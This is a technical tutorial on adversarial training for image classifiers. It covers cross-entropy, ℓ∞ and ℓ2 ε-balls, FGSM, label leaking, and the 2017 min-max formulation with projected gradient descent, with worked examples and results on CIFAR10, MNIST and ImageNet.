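# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: projected gradient descent and the role of network architecture

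## Classifiers, losses and small input perturbations

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier on inputs altered to cause mistakes. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail on copies whose pixels differ by amounts too small for most people to notice. For each training image, adversarial training searches for a harmful alteration, then adjusts the network so that the altered image gets the right label. In the form that became standard in 2017, this is a min-max problem in which projected gradient descent (PGD), a repeated gradient search, carries out the maximization.

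The requirements a network must meet for this kind of training to apply at all differ from those it must meet for the training to work well. Explaining both requires a few ideas from ordinary machine learning.

### Architecture, weights and loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class. CIFAR10, the benchmark most of this research uses, consists of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and airplane. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a CIFAR10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores.

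Before training starts, designers fix that function's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide each layer is, which simple nonlinear function (the activation) follows each layer, and which layers connect to which. Training then adjusts only the weights, the numbers inside the architecture, written together as θ. Architectures in the same family can differ greatly in size. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight versions of an image network called WideResNet, ranging from 6 million to 316 million weights.

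The ten scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ become probabilities through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual measure of how wrong the classifier is on an example $x$ with correct label $y$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

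If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The loss rises to 2.3 at a probability of 0.1, equivalent to uniform guessing among ten classes, and to 4.6 at 0.01. It has no upper limit, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

Although the goal is to reduce errors, the error count is a poor training loss. It doesn't change when the weights move slightly, except at the rare points where a prediction flips, so it doesn't show which way to move them. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the scores, so it shows a direction everywhere. A differentiable loss used in place of the error count is called a surrogate loss.

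Ordinary training lowers the average of $L$ over the $N$ training examples, in the hope that the loss on new examples from the same source will fall too. Computing that average exactly at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the batch's average loss, and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

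$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step length, and $\nabla_\theta L$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Training repeats this step for many thousands of batches.

### Two gradients of one loss

The loss depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses $\nabla_\theta L$, which describes how the loss changes with the weights when the image is fixed. An attack fixes the weights and uses $\nabla_x L$, which describes how the loss changes with the pixels. Adversarial training consists mostly of these two computations, which are easy to confuse.

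A toy case makes the difference concrete. Take a classifier with two inputs, two classes and a single layer, $z = Wx$, where the first row of $W$ is (2, −1) and the second is (−1, 1). For the input $x$ = (0.5, 0.2) the scores are 0.8 and −0.3, the first class gets probability 0.75, and if that class is correct the loss is 0.287. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. For softmax with cross-entropy, $g$ is the vector of probabilities minus 1 in the correct class's place, here (−0.25, 0.25). The two gradients are then

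$$\nabla_W L = g\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x L = W^\top g$$

One SGD step on the weights, with $\eta = 1$, reduces the loss from 0.287 to 0.253. The input gradient before this step is (−0.75, 0.50), so an attacker can raise the loss by lowering the first input and raising the second. With the original weights, changing each by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.287 to 0.437. The input gradient depends on the weights, so the attacker must know $W$ to compute $\nabla_x L$ exactly.

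Backpropagation extends the same calculation to networks with many layers, starting from the loss and working backwards. At each layer, it applies the chain rule to the gradient with respect to the layer's output to get the gradients with respect to the layer's weights and its input. Training uses the weight gradient to update the weights, while backpropagation passes the input gradient to the previous layer. Ordinary training can stop once it has the first layer's weight gradients, but an attack also needs the gradient with respect to the first layer's input, which is the image's pixels.

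### Adversarial examples and the ε-ball

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial perturbation of an input $x$ as a vector $\delta$, from a set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations, for which the classifier's top-scoring class on $x + \delta$ is wrong. The altered input $x + \delta$ is the adversarial example. A well-known picture in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a network labels an airliner after faint noise is added. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because the same notes report that random perturbations seldom cause errors, while perturbations along a computed direction often do.

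The set Δ needs a measure of size, and the two common ones are norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest single change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ε-ball is the set of all perturbations of size at most ε in the chosen norm. Under ℓ∞ it is a box, because each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others.

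On CIFAR10 the usual choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes as the most common setting. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most code divides these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which 8/255 is about 0.031. A colour value of 100 can therefore become anything from 92 to 108, while a value of 3 can only range from 0 to 11 because pixel values can't be negative. Each change is small, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once. Counting only whole levels and ignoring values near the ends of the scale, each value has 17 options, so the box contains 17 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to check one by one, so attacks rely on gradients.

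Older papers often write the same budget as ε = 8. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) do so for CIFAR10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and the rules of the *cifar10 challenge*, an open invitation to attack their network, give it as 8.0 on the 0–255 scale. For MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits, the 2017 paper uses ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. This allows a change of 76 levels on the 0–255 scale, nearly ten times the CIFAR10 budget.

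There is a limit to how large ε can sensibly be. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier could then do better than always guessing one class, whatever its architecture.

The two norms allow quite different perturbations. Croce and colleagues fix the CIFAR10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and at these sizes neither ball contains the other. A perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget on every colour value has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, far outside the ℓ2 ball. An ℓ2 attacker can use the whole 0.5 on a single colour value and shift it by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

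### Access and accuracy

A threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the network; *SoK* (2020), a survey of methods for certifying robustness, lists its parameters and architecture. The attacker can then use backpropagation to compute $\nabla_x L$. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge of the network. One kind is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or borrows another network, computes adversarial examples on it, and tries them on the target. This often works, and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) gives the usual explanation, that models trained on similar data learn similar boundaries between classes.

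Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ε-ball. The two can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% for a standard network, WideResNet-28-10.

Exact robust accuracy is usually impractical to compute. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. So researchers run an attack and count the examples that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may miss harmful perturbations, so the result is an upper bound on the true figure. Certification methods prove lower bounds, which Croce and colleagues describe as often far too low. In practice, "robust accuracy" means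 accuracy under a stated attack at a stated ε. The common test today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that run in turn, each on the examples that the earlier ones failed to break.

The CIFAR10 results of Mądry and colleagues for a single adversarially trained network at ε = 8 show how much the attack matters. All the attacks below used seven steps of PGD.

| Where the attacker computed the perturbations | Accuracy |
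|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| A copy of the network with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| An independently trained copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |

The last three figures are upper bounds on the same quantity. Testing only with examples from the ordinary copy would have suggested that the network was nearly immune, but a white-box attacker of the same strength could defeat it on half the test set. White-box figures are the ones to look for in claims about robustness, and a transfer result alone deserves some suspicion.

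### The choice of norm and ε

The choice of norm and ε determines which changes the attacker may make to an input. The resulting ε-ball only loosely matches the changes that people can't see.

The choices are partly historical. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the ℓ∞ norm to a 2014 argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that digital devices round their measurements and so don't register changes below a certain threshold. It calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". The rounding argument doesn't justify ε = 8/255, which allows a change of eight whole levels in an ordinary image file. Later work mostly inherited the convention. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations with norms on pixels. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth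 assumed, without offering evidence, that these norms match human perception well. It also tested alternatives, including a standard index of structural similarity and distances inside a deep network, and advised against those as well.

Distance in these norms does not always match how similar two images look to a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that rotating a photograph slightly changes nearly every pixel, so the distance is large in any of these norms, yet the photograph looks the same to a person. It also notes that a perturbation with a small norm can remove an edge that a viewer relies on.

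Croce and colleagues use thresholds meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this at 8/255 on CIFAR10. They took the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which their most robust network failed under AutoAttack, and asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the altered versions. They counted an image as valid if two of the four got the label right, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the human judges made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the picture into one of a different animal or object. The study was small and the three people were members of the research team, so the exact count deserves little weight. But the judges also did about 25% worse on the altered images than on the originals, which is hard to attribute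 to CIFAR10 photographs being small and blurry. At least for attacks on a strongly robust network, ε = 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what the picture shows, so a perfect score on this test may not be desirable.

Robustness inside one ball is also weak evidence of robustness to changes outside it. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a study of classifiers that read ballots, tests six attacks across several norms because resistance to ℓ∞ attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks in other norms. When the study began, it was not known which norm works best for an attacker who has to print the altered ballot on paper.

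## Before 2017: training against one-step and linearised attacks

The idea of minimizing a worst case is much older than neural networks. In papers of 1939 and 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald judged a decision rule by its largest expected loss over all possible states of the world, and looked for the rule that minimized this loss. Mądry and colleagues trace their min-max formulation to him. For a neural network, the hard part is the inner maximization, the search for the worst case, and work before 2017 mostly replaced that search with something easier.

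### Worst cases that have a formula

Robust optimization, which Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski set out in a 2009 book, deals with optimization problems whose data are imprecise. A solution that is optimal for the measured data can become poor, or break a constraint, when the data change slightly. Robust optimization therefore defines an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the data might take, and chooses the solution with the best worst-case result over that set.

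For some models the worst case has an exact formula. In linear regression with data matrix $A$, targets $b$ and weights $w$, suppose an adversary may add to $A$ any matrix $\Delta$ whose entries, squared and summed, come to at most $\gamma^2$. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, cite the known result that

$$\min_w \max_{\Delta} \|(A+\Delta)w - b\|_2 \;=\; \min_w \; \|Aw-b\|_2 + \gamma\|w\|_2$$

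The maximization disappears, leaving ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. Nobody has a comparable formula for a deep network.

### A search for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", posed a different inner problem from the later one. They didn't fix a budget and maximize the loss. They fixed a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output it, with all pixels staying in range:

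$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

They called the exact computation a hard problem and approximated it. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients, to minimize a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss on the target label. An outer search adjusted the weighting to find a small perturbation that still produced the label. This method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but a deep network's loss isn't. The search still found an adversarial example visually close to the original for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

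They also trained a small MNIST network on a mix of the original training data and a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. These error rates are for unaltered digits, so they are evidence of better generalization but provide little information about robustness. The method was slow because each adversarial example needed its own optimization run.

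### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced that optimization with a single gradient. They fixed the budget ε in the ℓ∞ norm and asked for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Near $x$, a first-order approximation gives

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i a_i \delta_i, \qquad a = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

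Only the sum depends on δ, and because the ℓ∞ ball is a box, the attacker can maximize each term separately. The largest possible value of $a_i\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon|a_i|$, which it reaches when $\delta_i$ has size ε and the same sign as $a_i$. The best perturbation for the approximate loss is therefore

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Computing the attack takes only one pass of backpropagation. The two-input attack in the previous section, which moved each input by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, was an FGSM step.

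The same formula shows why tiny changes to the inputs can raise the loss so much. If the gradient has $n$ entries of average size $m$, the predicted rise is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only $\varepsilon$. Changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction has much less effect, because the increases and decreases in the loss mostly cancel. For a CIFAR10 image with 3,072 inputs and gradient entries of equal size, a random perturbation would typically change the approximate loss by about 55 $\varepsilon m$, compared with 3,072 $\varepsilon m$ for FGSM.

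Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but disputed it.

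### A linear classifier, where one step is exact

For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1 and the score be $w^\top x + b$. The margin $y(w^\top x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$. This loss always falls as the margin rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. A perturbation changes the margin by $\sum_i y w_i \delta_i$. Each term is at least $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the minimum and the perturbation that attains it are

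$$\delta^* = -\varepsilon\, y \,\text{sign}(w), \qquad \text{worst margin} = y(w^\top x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Take $w$ = (2, −1), $b$ = 0, $x$ = (0.6, 0.4) and $y$ = +1. The margin is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the loss is 0.371. The ℓ1 norm of $w$ is 3.

| ε | Worst input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 0.3 | (0.3, 0.7) | −0.1 | 0.744 |

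At ε = 0.3 the classifier gets the point wrong. The margin reaches zero at 0.8/3, or about 0.267.

The first-order approximation still underestimates the loss here. With an input gradient of (−0.62, 0.31), it predicts a loss of 0.557 at ε = 0.2, while the true loss is 0.598. But it gives the right perturbation, because the loss depends on the input only through one linear score.

Substituting the worst margin into the logistic loss removes the inner maximization, as in the regression example. Feng and Paudice (2026) still start their analysis of gradient descent from this formula in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the ℓ1 term differs from ordinary weight decay because it is inside the loss. When the margin is already large, the loss is nearly flat, so the term has little effect, whereas weight decay continues to shrink the weights.

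In the formula, doubling $w$ doubles both the clean margin and the amount the attacker can subtract, so the breaking point stays at 0.267. With $b$ kept at 0, training can move it only by changing the direction of $w$. Weights of (1, 0) would protect this point up to ε = 0.6, but a single direction has to serve the whole data set. Goodfellow and colleagues report that this exact attack, at ε = 0.25, raised the error of a logistic classifier with ordinary training from 1.6% to 99% at telling handwritten 3s from 7s.

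When the loss is curved, a one-step attack can lower it instead of raising it. Suppose the loss under a perturbation δ of one input is $0.8 + \delta - 10\delta^2$ and ε = 0.2. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.2, where the loss has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. The full-sized step overshoots the maximum of 0.825, which is at δ = 0.05.

Real networks are not exactly linear within the ε-ball. Many are piecewise linear, which means they are linear within each of many small regions and bend where regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network's output bends more along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation of adversarial examples, which may be too strong, since a path can cross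 many regions while the output along it stays nearly linear. But the finding does rule out assuming that one gradient step finds the exact maximum of the loss.

### Training with FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss at the FGSM point, recomputing the perturbations as the weights changed. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, averaging 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. They already described the procedure in min-max terms in 2014, as minimizing the worst-case error under an adversary.

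They also argued that architecture limits what this training can do. A linear model can't stay constant near each training point while giving different outputs at different points, but a network with a wide enough hidden layer can, because such networks can approximate any function of the relevant kind. They considered adversarial training clearly useful only for models with that capacity, and noted that being able to represent a robust function doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In their experiments, widening the layers from 240 to 1,600 units and using a new stopping rule reduced the clean error from 0.84% to 0.78%.

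### The min-max objective in 2015

Two papers from November 2015 wrote down the full objective for neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, posed it as

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{j=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_j \,:\, \|\delta_j\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x_j + \delta_j),\, y_j\big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions that the chosen network can express. The architecture enters the objective only through that set. Shaham and colleagues wrote the same sum as a problem in robust optimization, with an uncertainty set around each training example.

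Both groups then linearized. Huang and colleagues approximated the probability of the correct class by a linear function, which for cross-entropy leads to the same perturbation as linearizing the loss. Shaham and colleagues linearized the loss itself, and replaced each full optimization with one step up for the perturbation and one step down for the weights. They expected this to double the training time. In both papers the best linearized perturbation depends on the norm:

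- In the ℓ∞ ball it is the FGSM step.
- In the ℓ2 ball it points along the gradient and has length ε.
- In the ℓ1 ball, which limits the total absolute change, it spends the whole budget on the input with the largest gradient entry.

Huang and colleagues also tried an attack that linearises the network's output for every class and perturbs the input towards the wrong class that appears closest. On MNIST this was slightly more damaging than following the loss gradient, but it multiplied the computation by the number of classes, so they didn't use it in training.

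Shaham and colleagues tested the robustness of their retrained networks in two ways, but neither test could reveal a perturbation that only a longer search would find. The first was a transfer test, using altered images computed against the ordinary network. On 1,203 altered MNIST digits that the ordinary network always got wrong, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy to 79.96%, and on a similar CIFAR10 collection accuracy reached 65.01%. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly. In the second test, they attacked the retrained networks directly with FGSM, the same one-step method that had produced the training examples.

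### One-step training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, an image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced half of each 32-image batch with adversarial versions. Their preferred attack took one step of size ε towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, so it didn't need the true label. They drew ε at random for each image because networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that value.

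They also attacked with a multi-step version of each method, which changes every pixel by one level per step, recomputes the gradient, and clips the result back into the ε-ball. At ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, this takes ten steps. The table gives the share of test images classified correctly at that ε. The multi-step figures come from slightly earlier in training, when clean accuracy was almost the same.

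| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Multi-step, raising the loss on the true label | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Multi-step, towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap between accuracy on clean and adversarial images for the attack used in training, but did almost nothing against the two multi-step versions. One of them was even slightly more effective against the adversarially trained network than against the normally trained one. Kurakin and colleagues were somewhat reassured that multi-step examples transfer poorly between networks, though this helps only against black-box attacks. At ε = 16, examples computed with FGSM on one copy of Inception v3 fooled a second copy 56% of the time, against 13% for the multi-step attack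 towards the least likely class.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a model with FGSM, its accuracy at ε = 8 was 88.7% on the attacked images and 76.6% on the clean ones. The unaltered image is inside the ε-ball, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and FGSM was a weaker attack on this model than leaving the images unchanged.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation in such a simple, predictable way that a network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label and with multi-step attacks, presumably because the output of multi-step attacks is less predictable. They advised against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness.

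This explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never used the true label, and attributes it to one-step training in general. For some values of ε, the attack direction on the trained network lowered the loss, as in the curved example above. Even the least-likely-class results of Kurakin and colleagues show a slight form of the problem, with accuracy rising from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. A perfect attack could never do worse with a larger ε, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

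*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how training can produce this. The weight update lowers the loss at the point the attack returns. It can do this by making the network robust, or by changing the shape of the loss around each image so that the gradient at the image no longer points towards the harmful perturbations. The paper shows that one-step training has a global minimum of the second kind, so a network can fully minimise the training loss and remain easy to attack. Later work called a sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting.

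### Size and activation functions

Kurakin and colleagues also varied the architecture by multiplying the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 by factors from 0.5 to 2. They trained each version with and without adversarial examples and compared the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy. With ordinary training, a medium-sized network was the most robust. With adversarial training, the ratio kept rising with size, and at double width it approached 1 for one-step attacks. Against multi-step attacks the trend was weaker, with some exceptions, and no network's ratio came close to 1. The one-step result may overstate the robustness of larger networks, because they may simply be better at making such attacks fail.

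The activation function also affected accuracy. Replacing the usual ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with tanh reduced accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points on clean images and by 10 to 20 on one-step adversarial images. But every alternative tested improved accuracy against some of the multi-step attacks, so the ranking of activations depended on the attack used to compare them.

### Why the field stopped at linearization

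The obvious response to the failure against multi-step attacks was to train on multi-step examples. Kurakin and colleagues tried this and reported that it took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary. The computation was a real obstacle because every attack step needs another full pass of backpropagation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which describes itself as the first to scale the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues to ImageNet, used 53 machines in parallel.

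Researchers also had a theoretical reason to doubt that the inner problem could be solved. Huang and colleagues called it "difficult to solve in general". Shaham and colleagues called finding the exact perturbation "intractable in general", and mentioned projected gradient descent only in passing, as a tool for uncertainty sets of other shapes. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had judged the maximization intractable and had therefore linearized it.

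That judgement was reasonable for the exact maximum of an arbitrary network's loss. But one gradient step is not necessarily the best practical substitute, and Kurakin and colleagues' multi-step attacks had already found far more damaging perturbations in about ten steps. None of these papers reports whether searches from different starting points in the ε-ball reach similar losses, which Mądry and colleagues later tested.

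## 2017: the min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Huang, Shaham and their colleagues wrote down the min-max objective in 2015 and solved a linearized version of it. Mądry and colleagues went back to the full objective in 2017. They treated it as a statement of what a robust classifier should guarantee, and approached the inner maximization with many small gradient steps instead of a single large one. They also tested experimentally whether this search gives consistent results from different starting points.

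### Reading the objective

The objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

- $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss of the network with weights θ on the altered image, measured against the original image's label $y$.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may choose from. In most of the paper it is the ℓ∞ ε-ball.
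- $\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}$ picks out the highest loss that any of these perturbations causes.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that images and their labels come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over it.
- $\rho(\theta)$ is the robust loss, a single number for each setting of the weights.
- $\min_\theta$ asks for the weights that make this number smallest.

In practice, training estimates the average from batches of examples. As in the 2015 version, the architecture enters the formula only by determining which functions the network can express.

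The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image. Suppose there are two images and two possible perturbations. One perturbation causes a loss of 1 on the first image and 0 on the second, and the other does the reverse. The attacker uses the more damaging perturbation on each image, so the average loss is 1. If the maximum were outside the expectation, the attacker would have to use the same perturbation on both images, and the average loss would be only 0.5.

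The objective averages the worst-case loss on each image, so robust loss and robust accuracy are related but can rank networks differently. For example, a network with a worst-case loss of 0.5 on every image has the same robust loss as one with a worst-case loss of 0 on 90% of images and 5 on the other 10%. A cross-entropy of 0.5 means that the correct class still has a probability of 0.61, so no attack succeeds against the first network. The second network misclassifies the 10% of images with a loss of 5 under attack.

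The attacker also moves second, choosing δ with full knowledge of the weights θ after the trainer has fixed them. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses that this order matters. The order changes the loss in a small game where the trainer picks a number θ and the attacker picks a number δ, both between −1 and 1, and the loss is $(\theta-\delta)^2$. If the attacker moves second, the trainer's best choice is θ = 0, the attacker answers with 1 or −1, and the loss is 1. If the trainer moves second, the trainer copies δ and the loss is 0.

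Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem. Strictly, a saddle point is a pair (θ, δ) at which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The game above has no such pair, because the trainer does better by matching the attacker's number and the attacker does better by moving away from the trainer's. Its min-max problem still has a solution, θ = 0 with a loss of 1. Likewise, the objective for a neural network makes sense whether or not a saddle point exists, and adversarial training doesn't have to find one.

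### The guarantee behind a small value

Mądry and colleagues were drawn to this objective mainly because a small robust loss rules out every allowed attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks.

With cross-entropy, the guarantee is easy to put into numbers. If some perturbation makes the network choose a wrong class, the correct class has a probability of at most one half at that point, so the loss there is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If a share $q$ of images has such a perturbation, the robust loss is at least $0.693\,q$. Turning this around gives

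$$q \le \frac{\rho(\theta)}{0.693}$$

A robust loss of 0.01 would mean that an attacker could fool the network on at most 1.4% of images. This bound holds however the attacker searches, but only if the robust loss is computed from the true maximum loss for each image.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is gradient descent restricted to an allowed set. Whenever a step leaves the set, the method moves to the nearest allowed point. An attacker wants to raise the loss $L$, so the attack runs descent on $-L$. This is the same as gradient ascent on $L$, despite the method's name.

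Against an ℓ∞ budget of ε, with $K$ steps of size α, the attack runs as follows.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation, with each coordinate uniform between −ε and ε.
2. With the weights fixed, use backpropagation to compute the input gradient at the current altered image.
3. Add α to every coordinate where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Clip each coordinate of the perturbation to between −ε and ε, and clip the altered image to the valid range of pixel values.
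5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ steps are complete, and return the last altered image.

Writing $x^t$ for the altered image after $t$ steps and Π for the projection, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Clipping is enough for the projection because the ε-ball and the pixel range are both boxes, and in a box each coordinate can move separately to its nearest allowed value. With ε = 8 and α = 2, an upward step takes a colour value that started at 100 from 107 to 109, and clipping brings it back to 108.

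The attack must recompute the gradient at each new point. If the gradient stayed fixed at the original image, every step would go in the same direction, and with enough steps the attack would end at the FGSM point. The paper prints the update with plain $x$ inside the gradient, which looks like a notation error. The code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* computes the gradient at the altered image.

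FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. The multi-step attack of Kurakin and colleagues also started from the unaltered image and already followed steps 2 to 4, so the update rule was not new in 2017. The random start matters most in training. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that with a fixed start, the network can learn a loss surface that is shallow at the training images and steep a short distance away. Mądry and colleagues used only one random start per image in each batch, since the next pass through the data brings a new one.

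### Step sizes and the ℓ2 version

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021) point out in *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* that very small steps need many iterations, while very large ones repeatedly leave the ball and can overshoot good perturbations. They set the step size α to at least 1.5ε/K, so that the K steps add up to at least 1.5 times the radius ε.

For training on CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues use an attack that takes seven steps of 2 with ε = 8. The steps total 14, but the allowed change to a colour value runs from −8 to +8, a distance of 16. A value that starts at one end can't quite reach the other, so the result depends a little on the start. In later tests with 100 steps, they made the steps add up to 2.5ε, which lets the attack reach the boundary from anywhere in the ball and still move along it.

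For an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself and not its sign. Writing $a$ for the input gradient at the current point, the update is

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^t + \alpha \frac{a}{\|a\|_2}\Big), \qquad \Pi(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big)$$

With α = 0.1 and a gradient of (3, 4), the step is (0.06, 0.08). If ε is 0.5 and the perturbation grows to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the projection shrinks it to (0.3, 0.4). Clipping to the valid pixel range afterwards never moves the image farther from the original, so the result stays within ε of it.

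Mądry and colleagues gave every ℓ2 step the same length because this makes the step size easier to tune. A fixed length also helps when a network is very confident and correct. The predicted probabilities are then close to 1 and 0, so the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, and a step proportional to it would hardly change the input. Some descriptions of PGD, including Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's formula, use the unscaled gradient, so "PGD with ten steps" can refer to rather different attacks in different papers.

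For most other norms, projection is harder than clipping or rescaling. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts therefore proposed using the Frank-Wolfe method instead. Each step finds the allowed perturbation that maximizes a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards it. Any point on a straight line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so the method needs no projection.

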